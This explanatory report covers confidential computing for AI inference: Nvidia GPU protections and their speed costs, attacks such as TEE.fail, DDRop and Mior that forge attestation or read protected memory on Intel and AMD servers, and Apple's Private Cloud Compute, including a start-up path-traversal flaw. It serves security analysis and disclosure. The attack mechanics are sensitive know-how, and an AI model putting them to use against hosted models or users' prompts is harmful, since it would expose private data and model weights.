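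*CloakLM* (2026) says that neither Hopper nor Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the GPU reads the model's weights on every pass and encryption would slow every read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says instead that Blackwell's B100 introduced HBM encryption, but the study could not test this because no cloud provider then offered the B100 in confidential mode.

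Judging by Nvidia's release notes, Blackwell probably also protects its HBM with access control rather than encryption. According to the notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory is outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic to that memory. The entry for the B200, which has HBM, doesn't mention such encryption.

Memory encryption makes little difference against an attacker who controls only the host's software, because the firewall blocks the read either way. To read unencrypted HBM, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside it, with a high chance of destroying the chip. Nvidia excludes such attacks from its threat model. Encryption is more valuable on the RTX card, because the wiring to its separate memory chips is easier to reach.

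### From one GPU to a rack

Many current models are too large for a single GPU, so servers split them across several GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Hopper has a mode that gives eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but it leaves NVLink unencrypted, whereas Blackwell encrypts it. Software support came later than the hardware. In August 2025 Nvidia still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid could test eight together.

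The newest generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one trusted execution environment that spans its 36 processors, its 72 GPUs and the links between them.

| Generation | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory | Most GPUs in one protected environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted bounce buffers | Unencrypted | Access-controlled | 8 |
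| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted bounce buffers, or TDISP and IDE where every part supports them | Encrypted | Access-controlled; accounts of encryption conflict | 8 |
| Blackwell (RTX PRO 6000) | Encrypted bounce buffers | Not applicable | Encrypted traffic to separate memory chips | 1 |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Encrypted direct links | Encrypted | Protected, but Nvidia's list of encrypted paths does not include HBM | 72 |

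Rubin also changes whom the customer has to trust. Nvidia's previous CPU, Grace, had no confidential computing, so a confidential Blackwell server depends on Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia. The new Vera CPU supports confidential computing, so a customer with a Vera Rubin rack has one fewer chip company to trust. But a single failure in how Nvidia handles its keys could undermine the evidence for both the CPU and the GPU.

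Nvidia now also offers a version without virtual machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that the company launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October for AI developers that want to run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The developer operates and verifies the whole software environment, so no provider's hypervisor runs underneath it.

### How much speed it costs

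Nvidia advertises confidential inference at "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its own tests of a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on a B300 server, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and the loss was 2% or less in only two of the fourteen test conditions. Nvidia ran these tests with recent patches to the serving software that a customer may not have.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, got similar results on B200s with well-tuned software and far worse ones without it. In a third test, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla's Anonym rented an H100 from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, measured as a share of the slower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, which the other tests use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

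All the systems in the table used Intel TDX, and each baseline is a comparable set-up with confidential computing off. Batch size, or concurrency, is the number of requests the server handles at once.

| Test | GPU | Model | Load | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4–256 at once; 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | −2.0% to −7.5% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4–256 at once; 8,192 in, 1,024 out | −1.0% to −3.6% |
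| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 at once; 1,024 in, 2,048 out | −2.8% to −3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once; 1,024 in, 2,048 out | −1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 at once | −34% to −39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | −15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | −17.5% |
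| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | Llama-3 8B | Batches of 1–64; 32–1,024 in, 128 out | −3.8% (median) |

The spread is too wide for a single percentage to be much use to a buyer. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity for a similar server with one H100, then testing with real traffic. This seems a sensible starting point for anyone who does not know how well their software is tuned.

### Where the time goes

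The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid traced the delays to the traffic around it, starting with the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, so a rough formula for the extra time per step is:

*extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds*

In one test of a nine-billion-weight model with a batch of eight, the software sent about 185 commands for each step, and each step produced one token per request. This added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, cutting throughput by a third. The delay hardly depends on how much work each command starts, so if a larger model or batch made the step last 20 milliseconds, the same delay would add only about 11%. *EnclaveX* (2026) found this pattern on an H200, where the penalty shrank as batches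 and prompts grew.

Better software can avoid most of these commands. A feature called CUDA graphs records a sequence of commands so that the processor can start them all with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the confidential step from 2.41 times its normal length to 1.04 times.

A separate problem caused the losses of 34% to 39% in the table. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. Confidential mode makes the software wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, and the loss in a single-GPU test with a 72-billion-weight model fell below 1% across the batch sizes they tried.

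With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink also reduces its bandwidth by about 10% to 18%. Software patches cannot remove this overhead, but it affects performance less when answers are long. When GPUs share each layer of a model, they have to combine their partial results at every layer. This exchange is large while they process the prompt, and the GPUs have to wait for it. It is small while they generate each new token, and mostly overlaps with reading the weights from memory. Longer answers spend a greater share of their time on generation, where encryption causes less delay. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 7.0% for 1,024, and to about 3% for 2,048.

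A larger model does not always fare better, though. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the 30-billion-weight Qwen model lost more performance than the seven-billion-weight Mistral. They did not trace the cause, but one possible reason is that this Qwen model uses only about three billion of its weights for each token. Each step may therefore involve less arithmetic than Mistral's, so the fixed delays would take up a larger share of the time. The Qwen model also reached its maximum load earlier in confidential mode.

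Longer prompts can also increase the loss. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers across GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. With a Qwen model whose attention layers they did not split, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

In the OpenPcc prototype, full attestation of both chips takes about two seconds, but the server reuses the verdict for several minutes. With *N* requests per verdict, the overhead per request is 2,032/*N* + 1.53 milliseconds, or 21.9 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000. The median delay before the first token grew by 6.7%. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, because the GPU had so little work that the fixed overhead made up a larger share of the delay. With 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, the increase was under 1%.

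Throughput figures do not capture all the drawbacks of confidential mode. Copying data from the processor to the GPU was about 15 times slower in Asad and Grunseid's tests. This matters mainly when a server loads a model, since the weights then stay on the GPU. Confidential mode disables the tools that engineers use to time work inside the GPU, because an attacker could learn from the same timings. It also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, which makes it harder to spread one model over several servers. It slows training more than inference, and training on eight B200s ran about 10% to 13% slower at the researchers' recommended settings.

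### Why not rely on cryptography alone?

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted, would avoid many of this server's weaknesses. The server would never hold a readable prompt, so prompts would stay private even if the GPU did not encrypt its memory or Intel had failed to protect its attestation keys.

Speed is the obstacle to using homomorphic encryption. *OpenPcc* cites THOR, which runs a language model under homomorphic encryption on a GPU and produces about 0.2 tokens a second. At that rate, a 128-token answer, roughly a paragraph, takes almost 11 minutes. The OpenPcc prototype generates about 88 tokens a second for a single user and finishes in about a second and a half. The two systems did not run the same test, so the ratio of 440 to 1 is only a rough guide, but even a large error in it would not make THOR fast enough for a chat service, because people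 read about five tokens a second, 25 times THOR's rate.

Other cryptographic methods have different drawbacks. SPRINT, for example, splits the computation among several servers that must not collude and adds noise to protect the data, but its operators must fine-tune a model before serving it. By comparison, the worst loss in the hardware tests was 39%, and software patches removed most of it. A provider can make up a loss of that size by buying more GPUs. More GPUs would also let a homomorphic service answer more people at once, but each person could still wait many minutes for a paragraph, because a language model must generate tokens one at a time.

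## Attacks by whoever controls the server

Hardware protection slows servers so little partly because their processors encrypt memory in a simple way. The same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form, and the processor does not check that memory returns the latest value written. Since October 2025, researchers have exploited both shortcuts on current Intel and AMD servers, using cheap home-made circuit boards. Other researchers have broken into AMD's confidential virtual machines without touching the hardware.

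All of these attacks assume that the attacker already controls the host. The attacker could be a cloud provider's administrator or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor.

### How encrypted memory can give away a key

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory and can observe or alter the traffic. In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used one to record what a server wrote to memory and read back. They could not decrypt the traffic, but they could see when the same ciphertext, or encrypted value, reappeared.

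Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both use an encryption method called AES-XTS. Its output depends on three things:

*ciphertext = E(key, address, value)*

This makes the encryption deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same output. Suppose that address 500 only ever holds a 0 or a 1, and that under the current key the processor encrypts 0 there as 7F3C and 1 as B219 (real ciphertexts are longer). Every time a program writes 0 to address 500, 7F3C crosses the wires. An attacker who sees 7F3C, B219, B219, 7F3C at that address knows that the first and last values match and that the middle two are the other value. If the attacker also knows that the program wrote 0 first, the sequence must be 0, 1, 1, 0. The same two values have different ciphertexts at address 501, so the attacker has to start again there.

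Those four digits could be part of a secret number. Intel's attestation uses a common signature method called ECDSA, in which the signing program picks a new secret number, *k*, for every signature. The program processes *k* in small pieces, fetching one entry for each piece from a table it has just computed. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries, then recovered *k* piece by piece by matching each fetched entry to the dictionary. The real table has more than two entries, but the principle is the same.

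Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the permanent signing key. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)*

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the private key. The host can see everything in this equation except *k* and *d*. Once it has *k*, it can rearrange the equation:

*d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)*

A single signature was enough for the researchers to recover an Intel key.

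According to *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), AES-XTS was originally designed for storage devices. Its determinism does less harm there because a thief who steals a laptop gets only one snapshot of the disk, while an interposer can record repeated changes at the same memory address.

Chuang and colleagues built their set-up for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, and companies that rely on TEEs had often argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. The set-up could monitor only one of the server's many memory channels, but this was a minor limitation because whoever runs the host can influence where a program's data are stored in memory.

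The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6. On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. They did this with "ciphertext hiding" available. This newer AMD feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a protected machine's memory, but it has no effect on an interposer, which reads the wires directly.

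### Passing Nvidia's checks without protection

The theft of the Intel key was more damaging. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single Intel-signed enclave, which holds a key that certifies other attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate". They used it to certify attestation keys they had made, and could then sign a report for any fictitious TEE.

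A model's owner has little defence against this. The attacker can fill a false statement with all the values the owner expects, plus the attacker's own public key. Every check passes, so the owner sends the attacker the key to the weights.

The researchers defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation without stealing anything from Nvidia. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This worked because only the program in the confidential virtual machine ties a GPU's report to the server, and the forged processor report attested to a protected program that did not exist.

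Dstack is a toolkit from Phala for running software in TDX. Chuang and colleagues took two dstack applications, a programming notebook service and a chat interface for a language model, and ran them without any TEE protection. Both still passed Nvidia's confidential computing checks. An operator who did this could read every prompt customers sent.

Intel would need to do more than protect this one enclave better. The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all keep the same master key in SGX enclaves. Without needing to forge an attestation, they watched one computer's memory, extracted its private key, and used that to obtain the master key for the whole network.

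### Old data that still decrypts

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, whereas DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, interferes with it. DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee, which would ensure that memory returns the latest value written and not an old one. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that can stop a write from reaching memory.

Suppose the digit at address 500 records whether an employee's access is valid, with 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. The program revokes the access by writing a 1, so B219 should replace 7F3C, but the interposer drops the write. When the program next checks, memory returns 7F3C, which the processor decrypts as 0, and the former employee gets in. The processor cannot detect that the value is out of date, because 7F3C is the correct encryption of 0 under that key at that address.

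An authentication tag does not detect a dropped write. In its integrity mode, Intel's memory encryption stores a tag with each 64-byte block, as *TME-Box* (2024) describes. An altered block no longer matches its tag, but a dropped write leaves the old block and its old tag in memory, and those still match.

DDRop uses an interposer board to make the memory module reject a command as faulty, then stops the module's error signal from reaching the processor. Earlier DDR5 interposers, including the one in TEE.fail, had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop's interposer runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, the memory in today's cloud servers. Battering RAM, an earlier active interposer attack,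 made two addresses lead to the same memory, but it worked only on the older DDR4.

The parts for one DDRop system cost $159 when ten are built. That figure excludes research, development and assembly labour, which surely cost the first team more. Later attackers can skip much of the research, because the team says it has published its board designs, firmware and attack code. These attackers still need control of the server's software and one visit to the machine.

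### From a dropped write to a forged attestation

A processor uses page tables to look up which part of physical memory a virtual machine may use. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only Intel's trusted firmware change them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps its previous contents, which the attacker has prepared to decrypt into working entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step succeeds every time.

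The attacker's next options depend on how the server checks memory integrity. By default, TDX uses a mode called logical integrity, which does not authenticate memory cryptographically. In this mode, the attacker can overwrite another customer's memory, but the victim has a different encryption key and so reads the new data as random noise.

An attacker needs only noise to switch on the debug flag, a single bit that determines whether the host may inspect a virtual machine. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching the flag on, so the chance of success within *n* attempts is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 97% for five. The host can then copy the virtual machine's memory in readable form through Intel's debugging interface and restore the original ciphertext afterwards. The virtual machine keeps running, and its attestation looks the same as before.

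The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the authentication tags. It blocks tampering between virtual machines with different keys, but the attacker can still tamper with their own virtual machine. They start one containing a backdoor and use the false page table to replace its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the virtual machine requests an attestation report, the processor signs the false measurement.

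DDRop works with a genuine chip, a genuine signature and a key that is still secret, so revoking stolen keys would not help. Cryptographic integrity therefore protects an AI company's model that is already running in an honest virtual machine, but the company could still be tricked into sending the model to a dishonest one.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on both AMD and Intel processors, but they claim to forge evidence only for Intel TDX. The attack also works against the server version of SGX.

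| Platform and mode | Effect on another customer's virtual machine | Forged attestation for the attacker's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX, logical integrity (default) | Attacker reads its memory and can switch on debugging | Yes |
| Intel TDX, cryptographic integrity | None shown | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Interference through out-of-date data | Not claimed |

### Why server processors gave up freshness

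Intel had already solved both problems on a small scale. The first version of SGX, for personal computers, gave every 64-byte block of protected memory a version number that changed with each write. *Secure Scattered Memory* gives the formula for this kind of design:

*ciphertext = value XOR AES(address, version)*

If memory encryption uses a version number that changes with every write, writing 0 to address 500 twice produces two different ciphertexts, so an attacker can't use the dictionary in TEE.fail to match ciphertexts to known values. If a write is dropped, the block left in memory has an old version number, and the processor rejects it.

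The processor also has to protect the version numbers. Each takes eight bytes, so they need an eighth as much space as the data. For 512 megabytes of protected memory that is 64 megabytes, and for a terabyte it is 128 gigabytes. A processor chip has nowhere near enough space, so most of the numbers have to sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace them with old ones. SGX prevented this with a tree, in which a second layer of counters protected the version numbers, a third layer protected the second, and so on up to a few counters on the chip itself.

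A taller tree requires more memory accesses. If each counter block covers eight blocks below it, going from 512 megabytes to a terabyte of protected memory adds almost four layers, and a single read may have to fetch an entry from each. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel could have added layers or kept more counters on the chip. Extra layers would have added to the memory traffic that was already slowing programs down, while on-chip storage would have had to grow in step with the protected memory. Intel removed the tree instead, which left only a small delay for encryption. *SecScale* (2024) describes the result as faster and more scalable, but says that it sacrifices replay protection, also called freshness.

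Large language models would have been hard to protect without this change. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about 30 times the limit Chuang and colleagues give for the earlier SGX. The change was reasonable for a company that wanted to protect whole virtual machines and expected them to run in guarded buildings.

The choice may be less stark in future chips. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a different way to detect old data and reports a 10% loss of performance compared with AES-XTS. Confidential GPU servers already lose that much in some tests, so many buyers might accept it. But the design is still research, and existing servers cannot use it.

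### Breaking into AMD's virtual machines with software

A provider could respond to interposers by locking its server racks and watching who opens them. This would not stop *Mior* (2026), an attack on SEV-SNP that requires no physical access.

Khandelwal (2026), in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. At start-up, AMD's security processor fills in SEV-SNP's table of page ownership. Researchers from ETH Zurich redirected these writes to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, so they needed a device that could return the correct values. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table remained unprotected, including the entry that was supposed to protect the table itself.

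In one test, the team used the hypervisor to turn on debugging for a confidential virtual machine that had forbidden it, then read and altered the machine's memory. In another, the team copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. The debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, and both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

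The Mior attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. It also requires a device such as a graphics card, and AI servers usually have several. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers the Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations potentially affected.

Mior is one of several attacks on the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that such networks are designed for performance and fall short of what security requires. Fixing any one attack will probably not solve this problem.

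Skyfall, which became public in the same week of November, reads data that a virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, without altering SEV-SNP's protections. Its researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had modified to pause at the right moment.

### What updates can repair

AMD can change the behaviour that Mior and Skyfall exploit. For Mior, it has listed security firmware, and for Skyfall, microcode, which adjusts how a processor carries out instructions. Both are dated 12 August. Khandelwal reports that AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Server makers then have to turn this into updates for their own machines, and someone has to install them.

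The person who installs the firmware update may be the one the customer is worried about. Attestation reveals outdated firmware, but this helps only if the customer's policy rejects it, and the OpenPcc prototype's policy does not.

A fix may also block only one of the ways to attack a target. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a missing check in the security processor's firmware that an earlier attack, Fabricked, exploited. The fix for Fabricked does not address Mior, although both attacks corrupt the same ownership table during start-up.

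No update can add freshness to servers already in use, because the memory encryption engine is part of the chip's circuitry. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the engine through microcode. Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a practical means of attack for the foreseeable future. Operators of newer Intel servers can turn on cryptographic integrity, which Intel (2025) recommends as a defence against attacks like Battering RAM. Cryptographic integrity would also stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' machines, but not from forging attestation.

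### Who is responsible for physical attacks

AMD and Intel do not treat interposer attacks as flaws in their products. AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position and says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or anti-replay protection, against an attacker with physical access.

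In October 2025, almost a year before DDRop appeared, Intel disclosed that the security company Fortanix had reported a potential attack of the same kind, using an interposer to replay old data. Intel put this outside the scope of its protection, as it did with Battering RAM and with WireTap, a DDR4 forerunner of TEE.fail. It also said that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, so a company that uses CVE lists to decide what needs attention could miss the problem.

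The manufacturers can fairly say that they disclosed this limit. Years before anyone built these boards, the 2021 paper explained that Intel had removed the tree. And no product can withstand every attack by someone with physical access to the chip.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to every server. They list three ways an interposer could get into a machine. A technician or contractor with access to the racks could install it. Someone could plant it, or swap in a modified memory module, before the server reaches the data centre. Or the authorities could compel a provider to give them access. Guards do little to prevent the second, and in the third the provider itself lets the attacker in.

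Chuang and colleagues also point out that manufacturers assume the operator will keep the server physically secure, while many services use TEEs so that customers do not have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home, as long as its attestation is valid. These services have misread the manufacturers' terms, but the industry's marketing makes those terms easy to misread.

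The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model supports the researchers, because it includes simple physical attacks. Adding a $159 board next to a memory module seems to be one, since it takes a few minutes and doesn't require opening the chip. The manufacturers' threat models cover fewer physical attacks than that of the industry body that promotes their technology.

The companies do not always apply their threat model strictly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that needs physical access. AMD called the attack out of scope but still released fixes in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence. AMD could fix that flaw with an update, so cost and feasibility may explain the companies' decisions better than the formal threat model does.

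A wider criticism of confidential computing is that companies sold hardware as protection against threats it was not designed for. Intel introduced SGX in 2015 largely to protect films and other content from the computer's owner. In the cloud, the same hardware had to protect customers from a provider that controls the hypervisor, while other customers' programs ran on the same processor. Intel and AMD designed TDX and SEV-SNP for the cloud, but these still share caches and other components with the host. Critics attribute the resulting series of attacks to these design choices and argue that patching individual flaws will not end the attacks.

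In the 2026 TDXRay attack, researchers at UC San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reconstructed a user's prompts to a language model word for word, without breaking any encryption or opening the server. Before the model can process a prompt, software in a TDX virtual machine looks up each piece of text in a table. The researchers worked out the prompts by watching which parts of the table the software accessed.

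The historical argument applies better to caches than to memory. Intel designed the desktop version of SGX on the assumption that the person holding the computer was the attacker, and gave it freshness protection. Intel removed that protection when it moved SGX to servers. In this respect, the desktop design would suit a machine held by an attacker better than the server design does.

The critics still consider the technology worth using. It protects customer data from a curious administrator with ordinary tools and from most intruders who take over the host's software. They object to the promise that "even the infrastructure provider cannot access your data", which is true only if the provider does not mount attacks like these.

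### What this means for a machine that nobody guards

Someone installing an interposer in a data centre has to get past guards, locked racks and colleagues, but a server in the back room of a shop may have none of these protections. DDRop needs only one short visit to the server, so a repair technician or a cleaner would have time to install the interposer, and the attacker could do the rest through software.

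De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of ordinary laptops and phones need not worry about DDRop, which targets confidential computing on DDR5 servers. The same reasoning would apply to most cameras and small gateways. But a branch server with a current Xeon or EPYC processor has the same weakness as one in a data centre, and much less physical security.

An unguarded server can also endanger guarded ones. An attacker with the key stolen in TEE.fail can sign reports on any processor, and so could pass off a server in a garage as one in a well-run data centre. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers verify where a machine is, or accept only specific chips they know are in secure places. Several blockchain services were introducing such checks. Intel advises customers to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says platform owners can use their certificates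 to show which machines they control.

These measures again rely on evidence that the server is in a guarded building. An honest operator of a roadside cabinet or a shop server can't provide that evidence. Intel's advice is also hard to reconcile with its white paper, which claims that an enclave can bring devices with limited physical controls close to the security of a data centre.

A company that puts AI on such machines can still limit the damage by giving each server its own keys, rather than repeating Secret's mistake of storing one master key everywhere. A thief who breaks into one server then gets only that server's prompts and records. Separate keys protect the model much less, because every server holds the same weights and the thief needs to break into only one. Until processors guarantee freshness again, it is safer to keep the most valuable models in guarded buildings and send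 unguarded servers only models that the company could accept losing.

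## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple launched it in 2024 on servers built around its own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, where Google owns and runs the machines. Apple says its privacy requirements are the same in both places, but it had to add several protections to meet them on Google's hardware.

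### The five requirements

A PCC server has to decrypt each prompt, unlike an encrypted messaging service, which can keep messages private because it never needs to decrypt them. In June 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set out five requirements for servers that handle decrypted personal data.

Stateless computation means that a node (a single PCC server) uses a person's data only to answer their request and keeps nothing afterwards. The inference software deletes the data when it finishes, and the node regularly recycles the software's memory in case any data remained. The node also encrypts its data disk with random keys. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, generates new keys at every restart and never saves them, so nobody can decrypt what was on the disk before the restart.

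Apple also wants enforceable guarantees, which depend on technical mechanisms rather than on staff following rules. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and it cannot load or compile new code while running. The load balancers that direct traffic to the nodes have no keys to decrypt requests, so an engineer who turned on logging there by mistake would collect no readable prompts.

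"No privileged runtime access" means that there is no back door, even for emergencies. The nodes have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose log. They can send out only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. A tool like MiniMax's link monitor would have had to pass that review.

Non-targetability means an attacker who breaks into one node can't choose whose requests arrive there. Apple assumes a sophisticated attacker with physical access might get data out of a node, and this requirement limits the damage. Verifiable transparency means outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it is what runs in production.

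### A request from an iPhone

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long letter from a hospital, and the phone passes the job to PCC.

1. The phone puts together the prompt, the name of the model it needs and a few settings. It adds a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without showing who sent it.
2. The phone contacts PCC through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer learns which model the phone needs, but not who is asking, and offers a subset of nodes that are likely to be free.
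3. The phone checks each node's certificate. It then compares the measurements in the node's attestation with the transparency log, a public list of PCC software releases. If the measurements match no release in the log, the phone will not send that node any data.
4. The phone encrypts the letter and locks the decryption key separately for each node that passed. No other machine can unlock it.
5. One of those nodes decrypts the letter, runs the model and returns the summary. Nodes can also share work. According to the contents list of Apple's security guide that ConductAtlas recorded in July 2026, a node first checks the other nodes' attestations on the phone's behalf.

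The credential in step 1 uses a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. Small numbers are enough to show how. Let the issuer's public numbers be *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and its private number *d* = 7. The phone picks a credential, *m* = 5, and a random number to disguise it, *r* = 2. It sends the issuer

*m·rᵉ mod n = 5·2³ mod 33 = 7*

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs the 7 by computing 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The phone divides this by *r* and gets 14, which is the signature the issuer would have given to 5 itself. Anyone can later confirm that 14³ mod 33 = 5, so the credential is valid. But the issuer saw only 7 and 28, and with a different *r* another credential would also have become 7, so it can't tell which user holds the 5. Real credentials use numbers hundreds of digits long.

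Encrypting each request for only a subset of nodes, as in step 2, limits what a single compromised node can read. If a fleet had 10,000 nodes and phones encrypted each request for 50 of them, one compromised node could decrypt about 0.5% of requests. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer a particular person's requests to that node by internet address. Apple has also made it possible to check the choice of nodes statistically, and a load balancer that kept favouring one node would leave a pattern.

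### Inspecting the logged software

Apple can add a release to the log but cannot remove one without detection. To run a version that spied on one person, Apple would have to list it publicly. Cohere's Model Vault had no equivalent at launch, because Cohere approved its own measurements and had not yet published its software. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, called Apple's design "far better than many other existing designs".

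A log entry contains only a measurement, though, and researchers need the program itself. Apple promises to publish each program within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Until then, phones can send data to a release that no outsider has inspected, so the log is better at deterring a bad release than at blocking one.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers also can't rebuild the programs from source code and check that the result is identical. Apple publishes the source of only some security-critical parts, so researchers work largely from compiled programs, which are harder to read.

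The paper's main argument is that even a perfect match would not show whether PCC learns from users' prompts. Approved software has to read a prompt to answer it, and could use the same access to compute a training update. Reading the code may not be enough to rule this out, because a model's weights can respond to particular data in ways the surrounding code doesn't show. The paper claims only that current evidence can't exclude this possibility, not that Apple does it.

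*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) explains that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget a request, so users also depend on the software to delete it. Deletion has become more complicated since Apple promised in 2024 that no data would remain after the response. The July contents list includes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps a limited amount of information from one request to the next while the connection stays open.

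### A flaw in the start-up software

Apple provides a Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC's software on a Mac so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, used it to find CVE-2026-20685. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the flaw to `darwin-init`, the first ordinary program to run when a node starts. It has full administrator ("root") rights, and it downloads and unpacks the rest of the node's software.

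`darwin-init` reads the first four bytes of each package to decide how to unpack it. It recognises two of Apple's archive formats and sends everything else to a general-purpose routine. That includes tar, a common format whose identifying mark comes more than 250 bytes into the file.

The general routine wrote each file to the path given by its name in the archive. A file name can contain "../", which means "go up one folder". The routine was supposed to unpack files into a folder inside `/var/tmp/darwin-init/cryptex/`, but a file whose name began with four "../" steps would end up in `/var` instead.

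Two checks could have prevented this. The first, a function for validating the package's configuration, was empty in Apple's published source. The second compared the package with a known hash, but it was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. Selmanaj was able to write files as root during start-up and send the node's telemetry (its reports on inference and other activity) to his own server.

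An ordinary internet user could not have carried out this attack. The official record, MITRE's *CVE 2026 20685* (2026), describes an attacker in "a privileged network position" who may be able to leak sensitive information. GCVE's *fkie cve 2026 20685* (2026) rates the severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10, assuming that the attacker is on an adjacent network. Selmanaj demonstrated the attack in the research environment, and the official record does not mention any real leak. Redirected telemetry is not the same as stolen prompts, because Apple restricts what telemetry may contain.

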